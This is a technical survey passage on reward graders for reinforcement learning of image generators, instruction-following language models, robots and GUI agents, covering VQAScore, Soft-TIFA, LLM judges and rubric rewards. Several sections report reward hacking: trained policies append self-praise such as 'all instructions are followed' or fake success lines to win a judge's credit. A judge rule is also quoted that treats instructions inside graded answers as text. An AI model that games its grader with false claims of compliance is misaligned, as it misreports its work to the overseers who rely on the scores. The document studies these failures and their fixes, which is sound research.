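Later work has raised the score. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used Flow-GRPO's training prompts on a different kind of generator, which first writes an image as 729 tokens, much as a language model writes text, and then turns them into a picture with a diffusion model. The researchers trained only the part that writes the tokens, and the model scored 0.91, so the method evidently doesn't depend on one architecture. They conclude that the main difficulty in this kind of training is now designing the metric, rather than the learning algorithm.

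Shen and colleagues kept Flow-GRPO's reward but changed how strongly it affects each part of the image. Flow-GRPO applies an image's advantage equally everywhere, including the background. Their method uses the generator's attention weights, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the image, to strengthen the update in the regions that matter for the prompt. The GenEval score rose from 0.95 to 0.9759. The largest gain was in attribute binding, from 0.86 to 0.94, as one would expect because that task depends on putting the right colour on the right object.

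Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, trained a small language model to rewrite prompts at the same time as they trained the generator Flux.1-dev to draw them. Each group had eight images, two from the original prompt and six from rewritten versions. With rewriting, the result was 0.97 on GenEval, and without it 0.94. (Training on three rewards at once brought the 0.97 down to 0.93.)

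These results are good evidence about training methods but poor evidence about which model follows instructions best. Methods trained on the same reward can fairly be compared on how fast they reach it, and PromptRL matched Flow-GRPO's final reward with about half as many generated images. But Ghosh and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved a model's overall score by 0.01 to 0.02. When Wang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO's model through GenEval with their own settings, it scored 0.92 instead of 0.95, a larger difference than the one between 0.95 and 0.97. The top models also don't all start from the same generator.

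Wang and colleagues also found that much of the gain depended on the wording of the prompts. They had a VLM paraphrase GenEval's prompts without changing the meaning. Stable Diffusion 3, which had no such training, did slightly better on the paraphrases, scoring 0.63 against 0.58, while Flow-GRPO's model fell from 0.92 to 0.81. Most of the improvement survived, but some of what Flow-GRPO's model had learned was tied to sentences of the form "a photo of". Wang and colleagues' own generator was also sensitive to wording. When they trained it only on rewritten prompts, it scored 0.83 on the original wording, compared with 0.94 when two images in each group kept the original prompt.

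*RAISE* (2026) reaches 0.94 on GenEval without training the generator. It checks each image against the prompt's requirements, then revises the prompt or the image. This takes about seven VLM calls, compared with 64 for an earlier method of the same kind. Generators can therefore already produce most of these images if something finds and repairs the failures. Part of what Flow-GRPO did, then, was to train a policy to produce on the first attempt what it could previously produce only sometimes. Flow-GRPO does the checking once, during training, while RAISE repeats it for every request.

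## Grading images by asking a vision-language model

An object detector identifies known objects in a picture and draws a box around each. A VLM answers questions in ordinary language, so a developer can ask about anything visible. Hu and colleagues list activities, weather, materials, shapes and sizes among the things that earlier detector-based graders missed.

Detectors also have trouble with unusual scenes and viewpoints, as when GenEval's detector mistook a dining table in Bagel's image for a bench. In a picture taken from above, a couch can be below a cup even though their bounding boxes are level. Other relations can't be judged from boxes at all, such as whether a dog is chasing a pig or playing with it.

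### Turning answers into scores

TIFA gives the VLM a list of possible answers to each question. For "a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", one question is whether the dog is wet or dry, and the expected answer is "wet". The VLM picks the most likely option. In symbols, the image's score is

TIFA = (1/N) × Σ [answer(i) = expected(i)]

Here N is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Most of the VLMs Hu and colleagues used in 2023 couldn't choose from a list, so those VLMs gave free-form answers and a separate text model picked the option closest in meaning.

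Scoring only the VLM's most likely answer discards its confidence. Suppose the VLM answers three questions about each of two pictures, and assigns the expected answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 for the first picture and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 for the second. If the expected answer is the most likely one each time, both pictures score 1 under TIFA, and GRPO cannot learn from the difference between them.

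VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), keeps the probability and puts the whole prompt into one question: "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

The program can supply the answer "Yes" and read the probability that the VLM assigns to it, which takes a single pass and doesn't require the VLM to write an answer. No questions have to be generated, so none can be missing or duplicated, but the score doesn't show which requirement failed.

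Soft-TIFA, the method behind the scores for the bicycles and cows, asks one question per atom and averages the results:

Soft-TIFA = mean of p(1), p(2), …, p(N)

where p(i) is the probability of the expected answer to question i. Kamath and colleagues use both the arithmetic and the geometric mean.

The two pictures above get arithmetic means of 0.80 and 0.94, so training would favour the second. This is useful if the VLM's confidence was lower because the first picture was a doubtful match for the prompt. If the first picture was correct but hard to read, training still pushes the policy towards pictures that are easy for this VLM to read.

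The arithmetic mean, averaged over a generator's images, was close to the share of atoms that people marked correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 82.8%, against 84.4% from people. The geometric mean overestimated the share of prompts drawn entirely correctly, at 44.6% against 31.0%. This would make it a poor measure of how good a generator is, but GRPO only uses the differences in score between images of the same prompt.

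### How well the scores agree with people

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods with human labels on images from eight generators. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (guessing would give 50%). An image counted as correct only if it met every requirement in its prompt.

| Method | AUROC with Qwen3-VL-8B | AUROC with GPT-4o |
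|---|---|---|
| TIFA | 91.6 | 86.6 |
| VQAScore | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0 | 88.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5 | 90.6 |

Soft-TIFA was the best method with Qwen3-VL, an open model, but VQAScore was the best with GPT-4o. Kamath and colleagues note that GPT-4o is closed, so nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what its reported probabilities represent. Even with Qwen3-VL, most of Soft-TIFA's lead came from images generated from longer, rewritten prompts, where it scored 94.4 against VQAScore's 90.5. On images from the original prompts, it scored 94.2 against 93.5.

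AUROC is an imperfect guide to choosing a reward because it compares images across different prompts, while GRPO compares only images of the same prompt. Short prompts are easier to draw correctly, so a grader that tends to give them higher scores gets a somewhat higher AUROC, but this tendency doesn't help GRPO.

*Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment closer to how GRPO uses a grader, because it ranks images made from the same prompt. The researchers generated nine images per prompt with DALL-E 3 and kept the one with the highest VQAScore, computed with a VLM called CLIP-FlanT5. This raised the average human rating from 4.11 to 4.33 out of 5. Choosing by the human ratings themselves would have raised it to 4.68, so VQAScore captured about 39% of the possible gain. Choosing by CLIP's similarity score lowered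 the average to 4.09.

Soft-TIFA's lead doesn't extend to all prompts either. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared it with VQAScore on three sets of human ratings, using a newer VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, for both. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the grader and people order the images identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. VQAScore led by 0.70 to 0.55 on GenAI-Bench, whose 1,600 prompts come from professional designers, and by 0.66 to 0.64 on RichHF. Soft-TIFA led by 0.76 to 0.74 on TIFA160. In this version of Soft-TIFA, the VLM wrote the yes-or-no questions, whereas Kamath and colleagues' templates supply a suitable question for every atom. Soft-TIFA is thus a good choice when the developer controls the form of the prompts, but VQAScore may well be better for free text.

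### Getting a score directly

A developer can also train a model to output scores. Han and colleagues trained FGA-BLIP2, a model with about a billion parameters, on human judgments of generated images. The model combines information from the image with its representation of each word in the prompt, then predicts an overall score and a score for each element of the prompt.

FGA-BLIP2 matched the annotators' labels on 77.0% of elements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted with a separate question about each element, matched them on 68.2%, which isn't impressive given that roughly half the elements were correct. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 76.9% after training on the same human labels as FGA-BLIP2. The labels therefore explain nearly all of the accuracy gain, and the main benefit of FGA-BLIP2's design is speed.

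Han and colleagues also used FGA-BLIP2 as a reward to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open generator. Qwen2.5-VL's rating of how well the images matched their prompts rose from 56.1 to 81.4. Training with Black and colleagues' LLaVA-based reward raised it to 78.6.

A trained scorer can fall behind as general VLMs improve. In Ramos and colleagues' comparison, VQAScore with Qwen3-VL-4B, which was not trained on human ratings of images, scored 0.63 on GenAI-Bench, compared with 0.56 for FGA-BLIP2. FGA-BLIP2 still scored higher on TIFA160, at 0.76 compared with 0.66.

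The simplest alternative is to prompt a VLM for a rating from 1 to 5. With only five values, many images in a group will get the same score, and small inconsistencies in the ratings can decide which images training reinforces. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Bagel on such ratings, and Bagel's GenEval score fell from 84.0 to 77.7.

### Scoring an image by reading the prompt back

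Huang and colleagues proposed a reward called SpectraReward, which doesn't ask the VLM for a verdict. The program shows it the image and then feeds it the original prompt one token at a time. At each position, the VLM gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The reward is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

R = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ log P(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t), image)

where x(1) to x(T) are the prompt's tokens and the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. If the prompt asks for two cats and the image shows five, "two" becomes less likely and the reward falls. In a test with a chair in place of a guitar, the probability of "guitar" dropped sharply while most other words changed little. The whole calculation takes one pass through the VLM.

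Some words are easy to predict whatever the image shows. They add the same amount to every image's reward, so GRPO cancels their effect and no correction is needed.

Errors are harder to detect when the prompt is long, because the reward is an average over its tokens. If the wrong number of cats lowers the probability of "two" from 0.6 to 0.1, its logarithm falls by about 1.8. This lowers the reward by 0.09 in a prompt of 20 tokens, but by only 0.018 in one of 100. GRPO rescales the rewards, so a small difference isn't a problem in itself, but variation in the scores of the other 99 tokens can hide it. Huang and colleagues tried adjusting each token's score before averaging and found no consistent benefit.

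They trained Bagel with groups of 16 images and compared several rewards and graders. They used GPT-4.1 to grade a separate test of instruction following, TIIF-Bench, which has short and long prompts.

| Reward for training Bagel | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" (VQAScore) | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
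| SpectraReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| SpectraReward, Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| SpectraReward, Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| SpectraReward, Bagel itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

The last row is possible because Bagel can interpret images as well as generate them. In this version, which Huang and colleagues call Self-SpectraReward, one part of the model generates the image and another measures how well the prompt can be recovered from it. This needs no second model, which saves memory and computing time.

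Self-grading did about as well as grading by much larger VLMs. Huang and colleagues suggest that a grader works better when it shares the generator's training data and image representation. Results from a second generator, OmniGen2, give this some support. Its average over four test scores rose from 79.7 to 83.7 with Qwen3-VL-30B as the grader and to 84.9 with its own 3-billion-parameter VLM. But each grader led to the higher result on two of the four scores, and changing only the random seed can move a GenEval score by a point or two. The results don't establish why self-grading can compete with grading by a much larger VLM.

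Huang and colleagues probably used Bagel as the grader for all three methods they compared (likelihoods, ratings and "yes" probabilities), because their likelihood result exactly matches the one from the self-grading run. A stronger VLM might have given much better ratings.

Part of SpectraReward's improvement over earlier work comes from the choice of learning algorithm. AlphaGRPO, which rewards Bagel for passing separate questions about each prompt, reached 85.0 on GenEval. Huang and colleagues used the same question-based reward with their own preferred algorithm and reached 88.0, close to the 88.3 from SpectraReward with Qwen3-VL-30B. SpectraReward's advantage was somewhat larger on TIIF's short prompts, at 85.2 against 83.3. SpectraReward also does not require writing questions.

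A further experiment compared SpectraReward with GenEval's detector-based reward, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the policy.

| Reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | GenEval 2 | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 79.8 | 18.0 | 73.2 |
| GenEval's own score | 92.8 | 23.7 | 75.3 |
| SpectraReward | 85.7 | 30.6 | 84.6 |

Training with the detector-based reward gave much better results on the benchmark that reward came from, but training with SpectraReward gave better results on all the others. The TIIF result is more convincing than the GenEval 2 result, because GenEval 2 normally uses Qwen3-VL as its grader and SpectraReward used a VLM from the same family in this comparison.

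SpectraReward checks only what the prompt mentions. Someone who asks for hot coffee may expect steam, but the prompt doesn't mention it, so an image without steam may lose little reward. The reward doesn't directly measure beauty or safety either.

### What VLMs still misjudge

Verbs were the grader's clearest weakness in Kamath and colleagues' test. For relations such as "chasing" and "jumping over", Soft-TIFA with Qwen3-VL-8B gave four recent generators an average score of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%. A grader that rejects many correct pictures of a chase gives the policy less reward for drawing one, and the policy may learn to exaggerate the action until the VLM recognizes it.

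Counting and comparing objects are also difficult. The table shows the correlations with human ratings that Ramos and colleagues report on GenAI-Bench. Both methods use Qwen3.5-27B as the VLM.

| What the prompt involves | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA with yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Spatial relations | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Counting | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Comparison | 0.53 | 0.52 |
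| Negation | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Qwen3.5-27B handled spatial relations about as well as attributes here. Winoground is a harder test. It has pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, each with its own picture. A grader passes an example only if it matches both captions and both pictures correctly. VQAScore passed 75.5% of the examples with Qwen3.5-27B but 40.7% with InternVL3.5-14B, so a weaker VLM could easily reward a picture in which the objects have swapped roles.

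Soft-TIFA's 0.06 on negation comes mainly from the scoring rule rather than from the VLM misreading images. For "a clown without a balloon", the question generator writes "is there a balloon?", and the program counts "yes" as the correct answer. A correct picture therefore gets a low score, and training on that score would teach the policy to add balloons. In a test where the grader chose one of four captions for a photograph, this rule chose correctly 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing. VQAScore chose correctly 85% of the time, because its question includes the word "without".

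Ramos and colleagues fix the rule by having the VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

agreement = P(yes, image) × P(yes, prompt) + P(no, image) × P(no, prompt)

Suppose the VLM reads the clown prompt and gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.98. A picture without a balloon, for which it gives "yes" 0.05 and "no" 0.95, scores 0.93. A picture with a balloon, for which it gives "yes" 0.95 and "no" 0.05, scores 0.07. Using this agreement score raised accuracy on the caption test from 19% to 88%. DEPICT averages the agreement score with VQAScore, and the average had a correlation of 0.72 on GenAI-Bench, slightly above the 0.70 for VQAScore alone. The weakness is that the same VLM answers for both the prompt and the picture. If it tends to assume that clowns have balloons,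 it can make the same mistake both times, and the program will count that as agreement.

VLM graders have long had trouble with small details. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 miscounted large groups, overlooked objects that were small in the image, and read "two shoes" as two pairs. Newer VLMs are much better in general, but Qwen3-VL-8B still missed nearly all the malformed letters in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 test.

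A newer VLM can be a worse grader. VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench fell from 0.72 to 0.66 when Qwen3.8-27B replaced its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. A developer who upgrades the VLM in a reward therefore needs to retest the reward on human-labelled images.

### Cost per image

Ramos and colleagues timed the methods with Qwen3.5-27B on one NVIDIA B300 data-centre chip. On GenAI-Bench, with about five and a half questions per prompt, VQAScore took 0.10 seconds per image, Soft-TIFA 0.36 and DEPICT 0.49. At those speeds, grading 256 images would take about 25 seconds with VQAScore and 93 with Soft-TIFA.

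The difference should be smaller in training. Writing the questions takes most of the time, but this only has to happen once per prompt because every image in the group can use the same questions. DEPICT can also reuse the answers that the VLM gives from the prompt alone, so it needs only one more pass than Soft-TIFA for each extra image.

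## Grading written answers with code and language-model judges

Suppose an instruction asks for a shop's refund policy in under 150 words. The policy should use the word "receipt" twice, suit twelve-year-old readers, and give a phone number only if the shop accepts returns by phone. A few lines of Python can count the words and the uses of "receipt", but only a reader can tell whether a twelve-year-old would understand the text or whether the answer met the phone-number condition. In training, that reader is usually a language model. Researchers often call requirements that code can check *hard constraints* and those that need a reader *soft constraints*.

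### Checks written in code

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known set of hard constraints. It has 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit, a set number of bullet points, a fixed closing phrase or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of them. It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because it's unclear what would count as success.

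Even these checks can fail a correct answer. If the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break an exact match. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. The loose check tries every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line, and passes the answer if any of the eight versions passes.

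The loose check reduces false negatives but adds false positives. If the limit is 50 words, a 58-word answer passes the loose check as long as its first line has at least eight words. In 2023, GPT-4 got 76.9% of prompts fully correct under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one, so the choice made little difference. But used as a reward, the loose check could teach a policy to exceed every word limit by one line.

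### From a test to a reward

A pass-or-fail check can serve directly as a reward, as in Tülu 3. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models were learning IFEval's 25 constraints rather than how to follow precise instructions in general. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, for a test called IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval.

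For training, they wrote another 29 constraints, each with its own checking function, and added IFEval's 25. A program takes an ordinary request and appends up to five or six constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions. The reward is

R = Σ v(i) × m(i) × w(i)

where v(i) is the verdict on constraint i, and m(i) and w(i) are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. If both are 1, an answer that meets three of five constraints earns 3. GRPO then compares 16 answers to the same prompt.

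This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The IFBench gain is better evidence of a general skill, because none of IFBench's constraints appeared in training. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checks to build pairs of good and bad answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of grading new answers during training. GRPO beat DPO by 89.7 to 79.7 on IFEval but only by 30.6 to 29.3 on IFBench, so GRPO's advantage in that comparison was mostly on familiar constraints.

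A reward made only of such checks does not measure the quality of the answer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that training with this kind of reward raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while a judge's rating of answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

### Sending each constraint to code or to a judge

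*VerIF* (Hao Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combines code checks with a language-model judge. Its 22,000 training instructions have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. Code checks the hard constraints, which cover length, format and keywords. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, receives all the soft constraints in one call and returns 1 only if the answer meets every one. The reward is the average of the code's score and the judge's score, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer that meets all the hard constraints gets 0.5 whether it misses one soft constraint or all of them.

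They first tested each grader by having it pick which of two answers followed the instruction better. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, code was correct 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code was correct 13.2% of the time and QwQ 48.1%. Ties presumably counted as wrong, since some of these scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. QwQ did especially badly on length and keyword constraints, which require counting.

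They then trained the same starting model, an early version of Tülu 3, with different graders. The first column of scores is from IFEval, and the second is from CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints.

| Grader during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ for soft | 84.5 | 72 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
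| QwQ for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 59 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 71 |

Code alone did worst on both tests and lowered the CFBench score. The judge alone came within three points of the hybrid, which is surprising because it did so badly on hard constraints in the pair test. Replacing QwQ with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length before answering, lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. Hao Peng and colleagues suggest that checking several soft constraints in one call requires step-by-step reasoning.

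QwQ's reasoning makes grading slow. A batch of 512 answers took about 180 seconds on eight H800 data-centre chips, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ's verdicts took about 120 seconds on one chip. The policy trained with this smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval.

Later pipelines route individual criteria similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), language models draft the rubric and tag each criterion for a code checker or a judge. The models can choose only checkers that suit the task, such as a bounding-box checker for a question about an object's location. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, focuses on rule-checkable constraints for its single requests and rewards an answer only if it meets all of them.

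### Inside one judge call

*RubricArmor* (2026) uses a short judge prompt containing the user's task, one criterion and the answer. The judge's instructions are to apply the criterion as written, without adding standards of its own, and to use "the actual answer rather than claims of compliance". If the answer contains instructions, such as a request for a pass, the judge is to treat them as part of the text being graded. The judge returns a small JSON object with a short reason followed by PASS or FAIL.

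He et al. put the whole rubric in one prompt, along with the conversation so far, the latest request and the answer. The judge gives a verdict on each numbered criterion and then a final YES or NO. For the request about hikes in the Ozarks, the sample answer met six of the seven criteria but failed the one on headers, so the final verdict is NO and the reward is 0.

The last criterion in that rubric requires the new answer to replace two trails from the previous one. A judge can't fully check this without the earlier conversation. *Rubricon* (2026) gives its judge only the answer and a single criterion, which keeps the prompt short but works only if every criterion makes sense by itself.

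### One call or many, with or without reasoning

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, compared four ways of asking a judge whether criteria are met. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Way of asking | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
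| All criteria in one call, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| All criteria in one call, reasoning first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One call per criterion, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One call per criterion, reasoning first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

For GPT-4.1 with reasoning, separate calls raised the Youden index from about 0.41 to 0.64. Reasoning helped in every case. It has to come before the verdict because a language model writes in order, so reasoning written afterwards can't change the verdict.

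The test probably exaggerates both benefits. Pan and colleagues built it from criteria on which four judges disagreed after grading the whole rubric in one call. The correct labels came from later rounds in which judges gave a reasoned verdict on each disputed criterion, a procedure similar to the method that performed best. In a sample of 160, people agreed with these labels 85% of the time.

Yangda Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, used human labels throughout and found that the effect of putting several criteria in one call depends on what the judge has to read. Accuracy changed little for research reports of about 7,000 tokens. For records of coding agents at work, which average 49,000 tokens, all six judges got worse once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

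With *VerIF*'s data, judging each criterion in a separate call would raise the number of judge calls per batch from 512 to about 2,500. Combining criteria in one call therefore seems reasonable for short answers, especially with a judge that reasons, while long agent records justify the extra calls.

Another way to use the same computing time is to have the judge grade an answer several times and take the majority verdict. Yangda Peng and colleagues found that three to five verdicts gave most of the possible gain. More votes average out random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

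The wording of the prompt also affects judges' accuracy, but not in a predictable direction. Telling judges to require explicit and complete satisfaction of each criterion raised accuracy on the coding records by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and lowered it by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6.

### With or without a reference answer

A reference text is useful when a criterion concerns a particular fact or meaning. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* receives a stored one for such criteria and can check whether the answer says the same thing in other words. An open request, such as a request for a party invitation, has no single right answer, and He and colleagues give their judge only the criteria.

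Overall similarity to a reference can make a poor reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how a terminal, browser or other environment will respond to an agent's action. In one version of the reward, a judge chose whether the policy's prediction or its starting checkpoint's was closer to the real response. Training converged slowly, partly because the choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. In another version, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and training barely converged. Scoring five separate qualities and combining the result with code checks in a nine-to-one ratio worked better. The two unsuccessful rewards were also yes-or-no signals, so the comparison doesn't show how much using a reference contributed to the poor results.

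### Training the judge

He and colleagues built their own judge for training instead of using an off-the-shelf one. They hired expert annotators to judge whether model answers met each criterion, yes or no, and explain why. They then trained Llama 4 Maverick on these verdicts in two stages. In the first, it learned to reproduce the annotators' explanations and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. In the second, it wrote its own explanations and verdicts on about 14,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'.

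| Judge | Agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick before training | 0.515 |
| After training on examples | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 0.723 |

Training on examples produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The finished judge matched o3-mini, but it was still far from perfect agreement.

They used this judge to train another copy of Maverick as the policy, with the all-must-pass reward and rubrics from their rubric generator. Their AdvancedIF benchmark has 1,645 prompts, written by experts who kept only those on which a model had failed.

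| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex single requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier in a conversation | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions in a system prompt | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge, multi-turn conversations | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

o3-mini graded every test except IFEval, so the policy couldn't score well just by exploiting Maverick's peculiarities. But o3-mini agrees with people no better than the training judge does, and the score on IFEval, the one test graded by code, barely changed. IFEval had little room for improvement, so its result is weak evidence against the gains. Still, the gains would be more convincing with human grading.

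The published examples also show what a trained judge can miss. One prompt is a request for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote an invitation, miscounted its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the whole invitation repeatedly. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote one clean invitation, but it contains ten exclamation marks, an error that a line of code would have detected.

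### Answers that praise themselves

In early runs, the policy began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers. The judge gave some of these answers credit they hadn't earned, so training made the statements more common. A better judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

He and colleagues then added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be clean, without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and complete, with a last sentence that isn't cut off. Under the all-must-pass rule, an answer that fails either one gets no reward. If the reward were the fraction of criteria met, self-praise in an answer to the hiking request would lose only one-ninth of the full reward, and might still raise the total if it persuaded the judge to pass two other criteria.

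They illustrate the effect with a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the added criteria, the policy followed most jokes with a note on which requirements they met, assured the teacher that all the jokes complied, and then repeated the set several times. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. They report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than a count of how often it occurred.

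The same thing happened with *Qwen-AgentWorld*, where the policy inserted lines such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions of what a computer would output. The developers based part of the reward on code checks, which such lines can't influence. They also had the judge require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, and removed the policy's reasoning before grading.

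## Grading robots and computer-use agents from video and screenshots

A robot putting a lid on a pot, or an agent moving a file on a phone, acts over time, and the grader has to work out what happened from a few video frames or screenshots. These may not show the decisive moment, whereas a picture or a written answer is complete when the grader receives it.

### What the recording leaves out

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a VLM fine-tuned to judge robot attempts from ten evenly spaced frames of the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera. The judge can miss a spill or a brief touch that happens between frames. Using only the last frame lowered the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.776 on robots and laboratories outside the robot training data. Some recordings don't show enough to judge the attempt, and a person who labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets marked 65 as unclear.

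Extra cameras help only if the VLM reconciles their views. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a robot whose gripper never closed on some grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be in the gripper, but two others showed them still on the table. The VLM received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

Screenshots of software leave out even more than videos of robots do. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a computer's true state, which includes its files and databases, from the screenshot that an agent or grader receives. If the task is to take two photos, screenshots of the camera app may not show whether any photo was saved.

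The policy also affects which images the grader receives. A camera on a robot's wrist points wherever the arm points. If a computer-use agent fills in a table correctly and then returns to the home page, its last screenshot doesn't show whether it completed the task.

### The main designs

The simplest reward is a yes-or-no verdict at the end of each attempt. *WebGym* (2026) used one to train Qwen3-VL-8B on web tasks, and the model's success rate on test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. In *Weblica* (2026), GPT-4o judges success from the task, the agent's actions and the resulting screenshots, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. This design needs only one verdict per attempt, but an agent that makes its only mistake on the last of 50 steps gets the same 0 as one that did nothing useful.

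A progress score can separate those two agents. Generative Value Learning (GVL) has a VLM estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. It shuffles the frames so that the VLM can't score later ones higher just because they come later. RoboReward, a VLM fine-tuned on robot data, instead rates the final state from 1 to 5.

A VLM can also compare two clips and choose the one closer to the goal. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, much as with human preferences. This avoids defining a percentage, but when both attempts fail, the VLM still chooses the better one.

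In 2023, several projects used CLIP or similar models to score how closely a robot's images matched a description or demonstration of the task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) retested one of these methods in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* and found that its raw scores for successful videos of the same task differed by up to a factor of 1,000.

### A reward that rose without any success

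Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every time step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B received frames from the attempt and returned 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. The reward from the model rose during training, but the simulator's record of true outcomes showed that the policy never completed the task. The model often returned 1 too early, for instance while the arm was still picking up the nut.

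To measure such errors, the researchers cut expert demonstrations into clips, one ending at each time step. A clip counts as a success only if the task is complete in its last frame, so most failures are unfinished attempts that are going well. On the nut task, the VLM passed 5.3% of the unfinished clips but only 0.6% of the finished ones. Its Youden index was therefore slightly below zero, worse than random guessing.

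At a false-positive rate of 5.3%, an attempt that never succeeds would collect about five rewards over the 100 steps of an episode.

### Using demonstrations to rewrite the grader's prompt

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the grader's instructions and leaves the VLM itself alone. A second VLM receives the current prompt, a labelled demonstration, the grader's error rates and five clips that it misjudged. It then writes a new prompt, which the program tests on all the clips and keeps if this score improves:

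score = true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate

The score weights the false-positive rate 100 times as heavily as the false-negative rate. A prompt that rejects every clip therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search can get stuck on such a prompt. To address this, the researchers ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best prompt.

The rewritten prompts describe what success looks like. The prompt for the nut task requires a gray circular object to rest fully on a red peg with no visible gap. Others are stranger, with one calling a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM identifies it that way, and another requiring a small green dot that appears in the simulated scene.

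| Task | Finished clips passed, before | Unfinished clips passed, before | Finished clips passed, after | Unfinished clips passed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
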